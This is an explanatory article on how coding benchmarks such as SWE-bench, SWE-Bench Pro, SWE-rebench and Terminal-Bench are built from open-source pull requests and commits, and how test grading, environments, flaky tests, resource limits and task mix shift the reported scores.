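# How coding benchmarks are built from open-source repositories, and how the building choices change the scores

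## What a coding benchmark contains and how its score is computed

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks and a procedure for grading the answers. Researchers run an AI model on every task and report the share it got right. Most benchmark builders draw their tasks from material that programmers have already made public, such as bug reports and the changes that fixed them, source files, answers on help sites, tutorials and notebooks. The builders then decide what to keep, how to word each task and what counts as a right answer. Those decisions change the score even when the model stays the same, so a reported 80% depends on both the model and the benchmark.

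The modern form of coding benchmark goes back to HumanEval, which *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced to test Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. HumanEval has 164 short Python problems. Each gives the model the opening line of a function and a description of what the function should do, such as add 1 to every number in a list. The model writes the rest, and small tests, an average of 7.7 per problem, run the result. The team wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large fraction of GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code, which already held solutions to existing problem sets. They graded by running the code because many different programs do the same job. Comparing the text with a stored answer worked badly because wrong programs from Codex often scored higher than correct ones on BLEU,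 a standard measure of textual overlap.

Two years later, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) instead took 2,294 tasks from 12 real Python projects on GitHub. The model had to find the right place to make changes in a codebase averaging 438,000 lines, where the developers' own fix changed about 33 lines. Claude 2, the best model tested, solved 1.96% of the tasks. SWE-agent, a follow-up system from the same project that let a model work as an agent, solved 12.47%, according to SWE-bench.

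Laboratories quote benchmark scores when they launch models. Launch announcements routinely included SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench that engineers had checked, from 2024 until OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop using the benchmark. OpenAI later reported that frontier models' scores on the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a successor with longer tasks, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Decoder, a news site, gave the same 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Rival models can score within a percentage point of each other. OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) lists 74.1% for the new model on a benchmark called DeepSWE and 73.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

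Scores also matter for safety. OpenAI tracks progress in autonomous software engineering under its Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities. When the company judged that GPT-6 Astra met the framework's "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity, it launched the model with stronger protections, including refusals to write proof-of-concept exploits. Developers can miss a dangerous capability if a benchmark understates what a model can do, and people can trust a model with work it will get wrong if its score is too high.

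### The parts of a task

A repository holds a software project's code and the history of its changes, and a commit is one saved state in that history. Each SWE-bench task gives the model the code as it was at the commit from which the developers started their repair, so it still contains the fault.

The model also gets a task statement, which is its only description of what to do. In SWE-bench, this is the text of an issue, which is a bug report or feature request that someone posted to the project. The issues have a mean length of 195 words. The model's answer is usually a patch, which is a set of line edits to the codebase.

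To run the code, a task needs an environment with an operating system, a version of Python, and the libraries that the project relied on at the time. SWE-bench packages these in Docker containers, which keep results consistent from one computer to another, according to its *Evaluation Guide*. Without the right environment, a test may fail because of the wrong Python version, even if the patch is correct.

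The reference solution is normally the patch that the developers merged from a pull request, which is a change submitted for review. Builders use it to sort the tests by running the relevant test files once without it and once with it. Tests that fail without it and pass with it are fail-to-pass tests, and they check whether the model's patch resolves the issue. Tests that pass both times are pass-to-pass tests, and they check whether the patch breaks something that used to work. All other tests are left out of the grade. The model has no access to the reference solution or the grading tests, and the grader does not compare the model's patch with the reference solution line by line.

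The median SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so in a typical task a single test determines whether the model has fixed the reported problem. The mean number of fail-to-pass tests is higher, at 9.1, because a few tasks have very many (the largest has 1,633).

### One issue, from report to grade

The task django__django-11099 is small enough to follow from end to end. Django, a Python framework for building websites, includes two validators that decide which usernames a site will accept, one for ASCII names and one for names in any script. Grosse reported on the project's bug tracker, in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, that both use the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`. The pattern is meant to allow only letters, digits and a few symbols, but in Python the closing `$` also matches just before a final newline, so Django accepted usernames that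 ended in one. Grosse suggested `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z` instead.

The developer who took the ticket confirmed that the leading `^` behaves like `\A` here, so they kept it and changed `$` to `\Z` in both validators. Those two changed lines are the reference solution.

The tests changed too, as two versions of Django's *test_validators.py* archived by the Linux distribution Debian show. In the older version, two tests each give the validators a list of names to accept, such as "joe" and "glenn", and a list to refuse, such as "o'connell". The later version adds "trailingnewline", followed by a line break, to each list of names to refuse. The old validators accept that entry, so both tests fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code, which makes them fail-to-pass tests. Another test in the file checks that Django refuses "godzilla" as a password. The username fix does not affect this test, so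 it can serve as a pass-to-pass test.

If a model submits Grosse's version, the harness, which is the software that runs the model on the tasks and records the results, resets the repository to the starting commit and installs it. It then adds the developers' new tests, applies the model's patch, runs the test files, and records whether each test on the two lists passed. All of them must pass, and a test that is missing from the output counts as a failure. Grosse's pattern differs from the merged one but behaves identically, so the task counts as resolved. A model that repaired only the ASCII validator would pass one of the two new checks and get no credit. A patch that rejected every username would also fail, because the same tests include names that must remain valid.

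Applying the patch can affect the score. A patch has to identify the right lines in a strict format, and the original SWE-bench scripts tried to repair a malformed patch before giving it zero. In the 2023 runs, 988 of Claude 2's 2,281 patches applied, 302 of them only after automatic repair.

### Resolve rate and pass@k

The resolve rate is the share of tasks for which the model's patch passes all the grading tests. Each task counts once, whatever its size, and a partly successful patch gets no credit. Under the SWE-bench guide's accounting, the total also includes tasks whose container never starts or whose run times out. If the rate is calculated from that total, a faulty environment lowers the score as much as a faulty patch does.

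HumanEval made a second measure common. Under pass@*k* the model makes *k* attempts at a problem, and the problem counts as solved if at least one attempt passes the tests. Making exactly *k* attempts gives a noisy figure, so Chen and colleagues drew a larger number *n* of samples per problem (200 in their case), counted the *c* that passed, and averaged this expression over all problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

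The fraction is the chance that *k* samples picked at random from the *n* all fail. With 10 samples of which 3 pass, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Computing pass@5 from the 30% success rate as 1 − 0.7⁵ gives 0.83, and this shortcut is too low on average.

The score depends heavily on *k*. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. One of the published example problems had a 0.005 chance of success per sample, which gives about a 39% chance of at least one success in a hundred independent tries. Chen and colleagues note that pass@*k* amounts to letting an oracle who knows the tests choose the best of the *k* answers, but a programmer at work has no such oracle. A further-trained version of Codex solved 44.5% of the problems when the team submitted only the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability, and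 77.5% when they used the tests to choose. A resolve rate from one attempt per task is a pass@1 figure, so it isn't comparable with a pass@*k* figure for a larger *k*.

### What grading errors do to the score

Both measures take the verdict of the tests as the truth, but tests make mistakes in two directions. An overly strict test rejects some correct solutions because it checks details that the task statement leaves open. A weak test accepts some wrong or incomplete ones. Let *a* be the share of tasks that the model really solves, *r* the chance that the grader rejects a correct solution, and *w* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The reported score *S* then has two parts, the correct answers that survive grading and the wrong answers that slip through:

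$$S = a(1-r) + (1-a)w$$

Take *r* = 0.15 and *w* = 0.10, values chosen for illustration.

| Really solved (*a*) | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Reported (*S*) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.170 | 0.080 | 0.250 | +0.050 |
| 0.40 | 0.340 | 0.060 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.510 | 0.040 | 0.550 | −0.050 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 | 0.010 | 0.775 | −0.125 |

The same flawed tests raise the weak model's score and lower the strong one's. A strong model submits many correct answers that the tests can wrongly reject and few wrong ones that they can wrongly accept, while the reverse is true of a weak model. The two errors cancel when *ar* = (1 − *a*)*w*, or *a* = *w*/(*r* + *w*), which is 0.40 here. The formula can be rearranged as *S* = *w* + *a*(1 − *r* − *w*), a straight line with a slope of 0.75, so the benchmark shrinks every real difference between models by a quarter. Even a model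 that solved every task would score only 0.85, and its developers might look for weaknesses in the model when the fault is in the tests.

Anyone who knows *r* and *w* can calculate *a* from the reported score. With the values above, a reported 0.80 implies a true share of about 0.93. If *r* is really 0.05, the same score implies only 0.82. A ten-point error in *r*, the strictness of the tests, therefore changes the estimate of *a* by about eleven points.

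The formula is exact for one model on one benchmark if *r* and *w* describe how the grader treated that model's own answers. It can be wrong if the two rates are measured on one model and applied to another. If graders accepted a tenth of every model's wrong answers, for example, no model could score below 10% unless the tests also rejected nearly every correct answer. Claude 2 scored 1.96%, so its *w* was about 2% at most. Many of its patches never applied, and Jimenez and colleagues found that most of those that applied but didn't resolve the task passed none of the fail-to-pass tests. A stronger model's wrong patches are more likely to be near misses, correct for the case in the issue but wrong for a neighbouring one. Tests detect these less often, so *w* probably rises with ability. If so, the table raises the scores of the weakest models by too much.

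The rejection rate *r* can also differ between models, and this can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model actually solves 80% of the tasks but strict tests reject 15% of its correct answers, while another solves 78% and has 10% rejected, perhaps because it tends to choose the same function names as the original developers. If *w* is 0.10 for both, the better model scores 0.700 and the worse one 0.724. At that level of performance, a difference of half a percentage point in *r* is enough to produce a lead of 0.3 points, like the one on DeepSWE.

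Weak tests inflate pass@10 more than pass@1, because only one of the ten attempts has to pass. If a model cannot solve a task, and each of ten independent wrong answers has a 10% chance of being accepted, the chance that at least one is accepted is 65%. The true figure is likely to be lower, because real attempts by one model resemble each other. Overly strict tests distort pass@10 less than pass@1, since a model that varies its answers may produce the form the tests require.

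The formula also takes *a* as given, and *a* depends on how the benchmark is built and run. Contamination, the presence of tasks or their answers in a model's training data, can raise *a* without making the model any better at new work. The harness can also raise it. Claude 2's score rose from 1.96% to 4.8% when the researchers replaced the files found by a keyword search with the files that the developers had edited. The choice of projects matters at least as much. With those files, Claude 2 resolved 15.9% of the tasks from Requests, a library for fetching web pages, and 1.9% of those from SymPy, a system for symbolic algebra. SWE-bench has 44 tasks from Requests and 386 from SymPy. Reversing those proportions would have given the same model a higher score.

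## Turning pull requests into runnable tasks

A merged pull request contains much of what a benchmark task needs: the state of the code before the change, the developers' fix and often some new tests. The builder still has to find a description of the problem and get the code to run, though it may be years old. Jimenez and colleagues managed both for about one pull request in forty.

### The three stages of SWE-bench

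The SWE-bench team began by downloading the pull requests of 12 popular Python projects, 93,139 in all.

In the second stage, a script searched each pull request's text and list of changed files. It kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed test files. It counted an issue as resolved if the title, description or commit messages contained a phrase such as "fixes #24", and it identified test files by words such as "testing" in their paths. That left 11,407 candidates, or 12% of the pull requests.

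File paths also determined how each change was divided. Edits to test files became the hidden tests, and everything else became the reference solution. SWE-bench compares the code at the point where a developer branched off with the code after the merge, so the result may include changes that colleagues merged in between. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) point out in *SWE-rebench* that a task can then include tests for features unrelated to the issue, and they give a SymPy task as an example. Their own pipeline instead uses the last commit on the developer's branch, if that commit still exists.

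In the third stage, Jimenez and colleagues ran the code. They read the installation guides and built an environment by hand for each release version of each project. A separate environment for every task would have made installation most reliable but taken too much work, and a single environment per project failed on older code. In each environment, they installed the old code and ran the new tests before and after applying the developers' fix. They discarded a candidate if any of these steps failed, which removed about half.

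SWE-bench also discarded tasks whose first test run produced an ImportError or an AttributeError. Python raises these errors when code refers to a name that does not exist. Here they often mean that the tests call a function the developers created in the fix, whose name a model could only guess. Finally, each task needed at least one fail-to-pass test. If half of the candidates were removed at the running step, these last two checks removed about 3,400 more. The remaining 2,294 tasks are 20% of the candidates and 2.5% of the pull requests.

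### What the filters leave out

The survival rate differs widely between projects.

| Project | Pull requests | Candidates | Tasks | Candidates that became tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 2,344 | 84 | 44 | 52% |
| Django | 16,914 | 2,880 | 850 | 30% |
| SymPy | 11,928 | 1,897 | 386 | 20% |
| Astropy | 9,469 | 1,016 | 95 | 9% |
| Pylint | 3,848 | 787 | 57 | 7% |
| All 12 projects | 93,139 | 11,407 | 2,294 | 20% |

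Django supplied 18% of the pull requests, 25% of the candidates and 37% of the tasks. Its share grew because its pull requests passed the filters more often, not because anyone chose to give it more than a third of the score. When Claude 2 received the files that the developers had edited, it did better on Django than on most of the other projects, so weighting its success rate on each project by the number of candidates instead of tasks lowers its average from about 5.0% to 4.4%. (The average calculated from the project rates is slightly higher than the published 4.8%.) This calculation assumes that the discarded candidates were as hard as the ones kept from the same project, but they may well have been harder.

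SWE-bench's counts do not show which condition in the second stage was stricter. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) gives a finer breakdown for 29.5 million pull requests from across GitHub. Only 29% of them changed any tests, and only 9% of those also had a link to an issue. Requiring an issue is therefore the stricter condition, though builders need it only to get a ready-made task statement.

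The two-line Django username fix became a task only because the developers also added two entries to the tests. Refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, is excluded almost by definition, because its tests should pass both before and after the change. Most speed improvements are also excluded, as is documentation that no test covers. The check for unknown names removes some new features. On SWE-bench's issues, 442 tags mark bugs and 167 mark features, but it is unclear from the tags how much of that imbalance comes from the filters.

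Projects that are hard to install also get left out. Badertdinov and colleagues keep each V2 task in a single container, which excludes much software that needs several services, an external database or a message queue to run. A web shop with a payment service and an inventory database is ordinary professional work, but it is much harder to package than a Python library.

SWE-bench also doesn't measure installation, since the model receives a project that already runs. *RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites GitTaskBench, a benchmark that gives agents the bare repository. In 65% of cases there, agents failed to get a working environment before they had started on the issue. Li and colleagues prefer to separate setup from issue-solving, because a combined score hides which one went wrong. That is reasonable for diagnosis, but the resolve rate then measures only how often a model resolves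 issues in an environment someone else has set up.

Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DevOps-Gym*, test some of the missing work directly. For their build-repair tasks, they searched the logs of automated builds for a failed build followed by a successful one, and used the developers' change in between as the reference solution. The best agent solved 51.85% of the 54 build and configuration tasks. Few such tasks exist because they take so much work to make. Reproducing one build or monitoring problem took an expert more than 10 hours, and about 40% of the build issues first selected needed several attempts. Coding agents could not do this work because, when asked to reproduce a failure, they tended to introduce a different one that was easier to trigger.

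### Starting from commits

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) builds tasks without requiring a GitHub issue, by searching a project's history for two consecutive commits that together capture the solution to a problem. The older commit provides the starting code, and the difference between the two provides the tests and the reference solution, again separated by file. The method can therefore use work that no one reported on GitHub, including work in companies' private code.

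The drawback is that somebody has to write the task statement, because commit messages are often incomplete and sometimes missing. Deng and colleagues had people assemble a problem description from what the developers had left, then add a list of requirements and, where needed, the names that the tests use. Professional engineers built the environments. The team ran the reference solution several times to find unstable tests, and people checked every fail-to-pass test and dropped those that were irrelevant or too broad. This process produced 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories.

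A language model can write the missing statements far more cheaply. Badertdinov and colleagues added more than 120,000 tasks to V2 by having a model write problem descriptions for pull requests without a linked issue, using the developers' own summary and patch. Because the model sees the patch, its description may reveal part of the solution. To test this, they generated descriptions for 509 pull requests from SWE-Bench Pro and had another model compare each one with the human-written material. It found that 23.0% of the descriptions contained implementation details absent from the human-written material, and 2.4% contained the solution itself. Such leaks raise scores. The team offers the added tasks for training and describes them as lower in confidence than the rest.

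### Letting language models build the environment

Manual installation kept the early benchmarks small. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) report in *SWE-bench Goes Live!* that setting up the environments for SWE-Gym's 2,438 tasks took over 200 hours of human work. Multi-SWE-bench, which extends the format to languages such as Java and Rust, took 68 expert annotators about a year to reach 1,632 tasks.

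The first SWE-rebench pipeline used a language model to handle installation in a fixed series of steps. The model picked out files likely to contain instructions, such as the README, and wrote a recipe giving the Python version, the libraries to install and the command that runs the tests. If the recipe failed, the model read the error log and revised it. It produced up to three recipes per task, and tasks from the same minor version of a project shared an environment. This worked for at least one task in 31% of the repositories. The pipeline narrowed about 450,000 pull requests with linked issues to 153,400 candidates and then to 21,336 tasks.

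Badertdinov and colleagues first tested the pipeline on 18 tasks that already had human-written installation instructions. It set up 6 of them with one recipe per task and 9 with ten per task. An agent that could run commands and see the results set up 8 on the first try, but it used far more computing, so they kept the fixed steps.

For V2 they switched from fixed setup steps to an agent. In a trial on 103 tasks in ten languages, an automatically built environment counted as a success only if it produced exactly the same fail-to-pass tests as a hand-made one. The fixed steps succeeded 12.1% of the time with one attempt and 15.7% with ten. The best agent setting, using the same underlying model, reached 27.1% and 62.7%. Typical failures included the wrong version of a compiler or language, a missing system library, and an agent that stopped once an incomplete installation looked plausible.

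For the full run, the team allowed the agent one attempt at each project, although ten would evidently have kept many more projects in the dataset. The run cost about $1,900 in model calls and covered 21,692 repositories, of which 4,006 yielded at least one working task. The agent worked out the installation from the most recent task in each repository, and the pipeline reused it for all the earlier ones, so older code probably dropped out more often.

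| Benchmark | Candidates | Tasks that ran, with a fail-to-pass test | Share | Who built the environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 11,407 | 2,294 | 20% | People, one per version |
| SWE-rebench | 153,400 | 21,336 | 14% | Model following fixed steps |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 583,809 | 41,349 | 7% | Agent, one attempt per repository |

SWE-bench had 12 well-kept Python projects, while V2 has 20 languages and thousands of projects of very uneven quality, so the falling share does not show that models got worse at installation. V2 later lost another 9,270 tasks, most because a panel of models judged the issue too vague.

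In SWE-bench-Live (Zhang et al.), an agent called RepoLaunch chooses a base system, installs the project in a container and tries to get the test suite to pass, searching the web if it gets stuck. A second agent checks the result and sends failures back. The first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 Python repositories, all based on issues created since 2024 so that models were less likely to have seen the answers.

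Li and colleagues later extended RepoLaunch to other languages and to Windows, and report a build success rate of 78%. This is not directly comparable with the 27.1% in the V2 trial, because RepoLaunch accepts a build if most tests pass, including those for the core functions. When people checked 100 accepted builds, they found two incomplete, both of which a later agent in the pipeline had caught.

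A lenient standard causes a problem that is harder to notice. Suppose a library is missing and 30 tests cannot run. They fail both before and after the fix, so they are neither fail-to-pass nor pass-to-pass, and the grader ignores them. The task still looks valid, but fewer tests can catch a wrong patch, which raises *w* in the formula from the previous section.

Many pull requests that build successfully still don't become tasks. Of 2,200 C and C++ pull requests, a model judged 997 to have a reliable description. RepoLaunch built 822 of those and produced working test commands for 710, but only 253 had a test that went from failing to passing. For Go, 700 pull requests produced 138 tasks. Among builds with working test commands, 36% became tasks for C and C++ and 67% for Go, so a mixed-language benchmark can unintentionally favour some languages.

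Automation also changes the kind of task in a benchmark. *SetUpAgent*, the tool behind *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025), automatically installs Python projects as they stood at the time of each change. The two benchmarks made with it draw on many more repositories than SWE-bench. Their fixes also differ from SWE-bench's on measures of complexity that correlate strongly with whether agents succeed, so one model can get quite different scores on benchmarks built through the same three stages.

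### Reading the test output

A test run produces pages of text, which a program called a parser turns into a list of passes and failures. Jimenez and colleagues wrote parsers for their projects by hand. In the 2025 trial on 18 tasks, some apparent installation failures were parsing failures, because a general-purpose parser could not process the output of Django's own test system.

V2 gives a model the output of a successful run and has it write the parser, which extracts each test's name and result. The model gets up to five more tries if the parser fails on other logs. Where possible, the pipeline has the test software produce a structured report, since in some languages, such as Scala, the order and names of tests in the ordinary printed output can change from run to run. For C and C++, the pipeline must also recompile the project after applying a patch. Otherwise the tests run the old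 program and the patch has no effect.

If a parser misses one of the tests on a task's list, that test counts as failed, so every correct patch scores zero.

### Flaky tests

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. The result may depend on the time of day, a network connection or the order in which two processes finish. Benchmark builders look for flaky tests by running them repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues validated each task several times and kept only those with consistent results. Badertdinov and colleagues ran each V2 task three times and dropped any whose results changed, which reduced the set from 33,049 tasks to 32,079, a loss of 2.9%.

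Running the tests three times catches the flakiest ones but misses many others. A test that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of passing three times in a row. The risk of a false failure also grows with the number of tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed, and its median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests. In SWE-bench-Live the median is 1,865. If each test had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing for no reason, a correct patch would be rejected 0.5% of the time with 51 tests and 17% of the time with 1,865. The larger task would still have a 57% chance of getting through three runs without a failure. Real failures tend to come in groups, as when a network outage stops fifty tests at once, so the true loss would be smaller for the same average failure rate. Running the whole test suite catches more damage to existing features, but it also raises the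 rejection rate *r*, which lowers strong models' scores the most.

Flaky tests are only one source of variation between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two harnesses. The score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. It varied even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model choose its most likely output every time. Any claim about how an environment affects scores has to account for this variation.

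### Missing and drifting dependencies

An environment that worked when it was built can fail later. Many Python projects name the libraries they need without specifying versions, so the installer fetches the newest ones. A project from 2019 may then receive a 2025 version of a library that no longer contains the functions the project calls. Zhang and colleagues use what they call a time machine, a modified package index that offers only versions released by the date of the starting commit. SWE-rebench records the exact versions after the first successful installation.

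Storing the finished container prevents most of this, but not if a task needs the internet while it runs. Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, had already pinned its container images in version 2.0. Terminal-Bench (2026) reported that version 2.1 repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. In nine, something outside the container had changed since the benchmark was built. Eight others gave too little computing power or memory for at least one valid solution to finish reliably, and some of the 28 had instructions that did not match their tests.

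Most of the agents tested scored higher after the repairs. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page compares 14 pairings of agent and model. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most, 12.1 percentage points, although the model itself had not changed. That gain reflects all the repairs together, because the comparison does not separate drift from the other faults.

Some environments never start, and a model's score then depends on how the missing tasks are counted. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure problems. A model that solves 70% of 477 tasks has solved 334. Its score on all 500 would be 66.8% if the other 23 counted as failures and 71.4% if it had solved them all, a difference of 4.6 points.

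### Memory and time limits

Anthropic measured the effect of computing resources on benchmark scores in February 2026, after noticing that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official ranking. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traces the difference to how strictly each system enforced resource limits. Container software has one setting for how much memory to reserve and another for how much memory a container can use before it is killed. Anthropic had set both to the figure recommended for the task, so even a brief spike above that figure killed the container. The official ranking ran on a system that tolerated such spikes.

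The experiment kept the Claude model, the harness and the tasks the same and varied only the resource limits, in six steps from strict enforcement to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% at three times the recommended amount, and to 0.5% with no limit. The success rate rose by 6 percentage points between strict enforcement and no limit, an increase very unlikely to occur by chance (p < 0.01).

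As resources increased to three times the recommended amount, errors fell sharply but the score did not change significantly (p = 0.40). Most of the attempts that had crashed would have produced a wrong answer anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points. Even if every attempt saved from crashing had succeeded, that would leave more than 2 points of the gain unexplained. Anthropic attributes the additional gain to approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large libraries or running heavy test suites.

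One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing the usual Python data science packages, and under tight memory limits the container runs out of memory before they write any solution code. Others implement the math using only Python's standard library and succeed. A memory limit can therefore change how two models rank, as well as their scores. Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction across several of its own models, though its size varied, and has not rigorously tested other companies' models.

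The effect on SWE-bench was smaller. Anthropic ran 227 of its problems ten times each with different amounts of memory, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. The score rose with each increase in memory, but the size of the gap is uncertain because sampling error over 2,270 attempts could be around a point. A smaller effect makes sense because repairing a Python library seldom needs much memory. Anthropic advises readers to doubt any lead of less than 3 points on benchmarks of this kind unless the resource settings are known to match. By that standard, the 0.3-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash on DeepSWE is not evidence that either model is better.

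Time limits also affect some models more than others. Terminal-Bench reset the resources for version 4.0 using Anthropic's method, which is to run the tasks with generous limits and then choose a limit that leaves the scores unchanged. Every task now allows eight hours, and frontier models rarely or never run out of time, though Claude Sonnet 5 occasionally did. It used 21.6 billion tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) on its full run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, so a shorter limit would probably have lowered its score more.

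The maintainers now number releases by how a change affects old results. The first number goes up when they change the agent's resources, tools or instructions, which means all models must be run again. If they correct only the grader, the second number goes up and the stored answers just need to be regraded. Because the first number changed between 3.0 and 4.0, scores from the two versions cannot be ranked against each other.

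## Choosing which repositories and tasks to keep

A benchmark score is an average over tasks, so it depends on how many tasks of each kind the builders include, even if every test is fair and every environment works. If tasks of kind *j* make up a share *q*ⱼ of the benchmark and the model solves a share *p*ⱼ of them, the score is

$$S = \sum_j q_j\,p_j$$

When a benchmark has two kinds of task, changing the mix changes a model's score by the change in one kind's share times the difference between the model's success rates on the two kinds. For example, a model that solves 80% of the tasks from Django and 60% of the rest would score 67.4% if Django supplied 37% of the tasks, as in SWE-bench, and 70% if Django supplied half. That 2.6-point difference is larger than many gaps between rival models at launch.

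### How much each project counts

SWE-bench's 12 projects contribute between 11 and 850 tasks each. The table also shows how two models did on each project in 2023 when given the files that the developers had edited. SWE-Llama 13b is an open model that Jimenez and colleagues trained to edit repositories.

| Project | Tasks | Share of tasks | Claude 2 solved | SWE-Llama 13b solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
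| Django | 850 | 37% | 6.15% | 5.19% |
| SymPy | 386 | 17% | 1.94% | 3.01% |
| scikit-learn | 229 | 10% | 5.41% | 3.12% |
| Sphinx | 187 | 8% | 5.65% | 2.25% |
| Matplotlib | 184 | 8% | 3.05% | 3.12% |
| pytest | 119 | 5% | 5.93% | 5.04% |
| xarray | 110 | 5% | 6.90% | 5.81% |
| Astropy | 95 | 4% | 3.23% | 1.06% |
| Pylint | 57 | 2% | 1.75% | 1.75% |
| Requests | 44 | 2% | 15.91% | 13.64% |
| seaborn | 22 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
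| Flask | 11 | 0.5% | 0% | 9.09% |

These rates average 5.0% for Claude 2 and 4.1% for SWE-Llama when every task counts equally. Weighting every project equally instead gives 4.7% and 4.4%, and shrinks Claude 2's lead from 0.9 points to 0.2. The lead shrinks only because SWE-Llama solved one of Flask's 11 tasks and Claude 2 solved none. That task adds 0.76 points to SWE-Llama's score when projects are weighted equally, but 0.04 when tasks are. Without it, weighting projects equally would have widened Claude 2's lead to 1.0 points.

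The mix of repositories can also change which model ranks first. If SymPy supplied 60% of the tasks and the other projects kept their relative sizes, SWE-Llama would rank first, 3.5% to 3.4%. Its advantage on SymPy comes from about four tasks, too few to prove that it was better at symbolic algebra.

SWE-bench Verified is even more concentrated than the full set. Django supplies nearly half of its 500 tasks and the five largest projects supply over 80%, according to Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*

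Deng and colleagues limited SWE-Bench Pro to 100 tasks per project so that a model could not gain much from being especially good at one codebase. No project can make up more than 14% of the 731 public tasks. The limit works better than reweighting a lopsided benchmark afterwards, because no project's result has to depend on only 11 tasks. The choice of projects still affects scores, though. On some public projects every model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks, while on others certain models solved more than half. Replacing a 100-task project where a model solves 10% of the tasks with one where it solves 50% would raise the model's public score by 5.5 points.

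### SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset

Running an agent on 2,294 tasks is expensive, so the SWE-bench team also made a 300-task subset called Lite. The selection rules removed any task that

- had an image, an outside link, or a reference to a particular commit or to another issue or pull request in its statement;
- had a statement of fewer than 40 words;
- had a reference solution that edited more than one file, created or deleted a file, or had more than three separate blocks of changes;
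- had tests that checked the wording of an error message.

The team then drew the 300 tasks at random from what was left. SWE-bench describes Lite as keeping the original's range of difficulty while focusing on self-contained bug fixes. It seems unlikely to do both, because reference solutions in the full set edit 1.7 files on average and none in Lite edits more than one.

The 2024 results, now of historical interest only, were higher on Lite for all six models.

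| Model | Full set | Lite | Tasks solved in Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.79% | 4.33% | 13 |
| Claude 2 | 1.97% | 3.00% | 9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 1.31% | 2.67% | 8 |
| SWE-Llama 7b | 0.70% | 1.33% | 4 |
| SWE-Llama 13b | 0.70% | 1.00% | 3 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 0.17% | 0.33% | 1 |

The individual differences are tiny. At its full-set rate, Claude 3 Opus would have solved about 11 of the 300 tasks, and it solved 13. The consistent direction of the differences is better evidence, although the six models probably solved some of the same tasks. Only 33% of Claude 2's patches applied on Lite, compared with 43% on the full set, so its gain did not come from better-formatted patches. Lite also made the models look more alike. Claude 3 Opus's solve rate was 1.9 times Claude 2's on the full set and 1.4 times on Lite.

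Some of these rules do more than remove hard problems. Models can rarely guess the exact wording of an error message, so dropping tests that check for it lowers the rejection rate *r* and makes the grading fairer. The rule about images also changes the mix of projects, because 32% of Matplotlib's tasks have an image in the issue. The difference between a Lite score and a full-set score therefore reflects more than difficulty, and the two are not comparable.

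### Small and large patches

Many SWE-bench tasks need very little code. In Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reports in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) that the reference solutions in its sample of Verified change about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in an earlier METR study.

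The engineers who checked Verified also estimated how long each fix would take someone who knew the codebase. They put 39% of the tasks at under 15 minutes, 52% at 15 minutes to an hour, and 8% at one to four hours. Brand and Denain found that the reference solutions in these three groups change an average of 5, 14 and 50 lines. The length of a solution is a reasonable but rough guide to difficulty, because a two-line fix can take a long time to find. When METR had engineers fix four of the tasks rated under 15 minutes, the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

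For SWE-Bench Pro, Deng and colleagues dropped edits of 1 to 10 lines as trivial. The Django username fix changes two lines, so it would have been excluded. The remaining reference solutions average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. Very long patches probably raise the average line count, since 20 to 30 of the public tasks change more than 500 lines. In the original SWE-bench, the mean is 33 lines and the median is about 15.

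Deng and colleagues contrast scores of about 23% on Pro with more than 70% on Verified for models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Patch size cannot explain all of that gap. The 23% comes from runs limited to $2 per task, and on the same tasks GPT-5 scored 25.9% under that limit and 41.8% in the main results. Pro also uses different projects and more languages than Verified.

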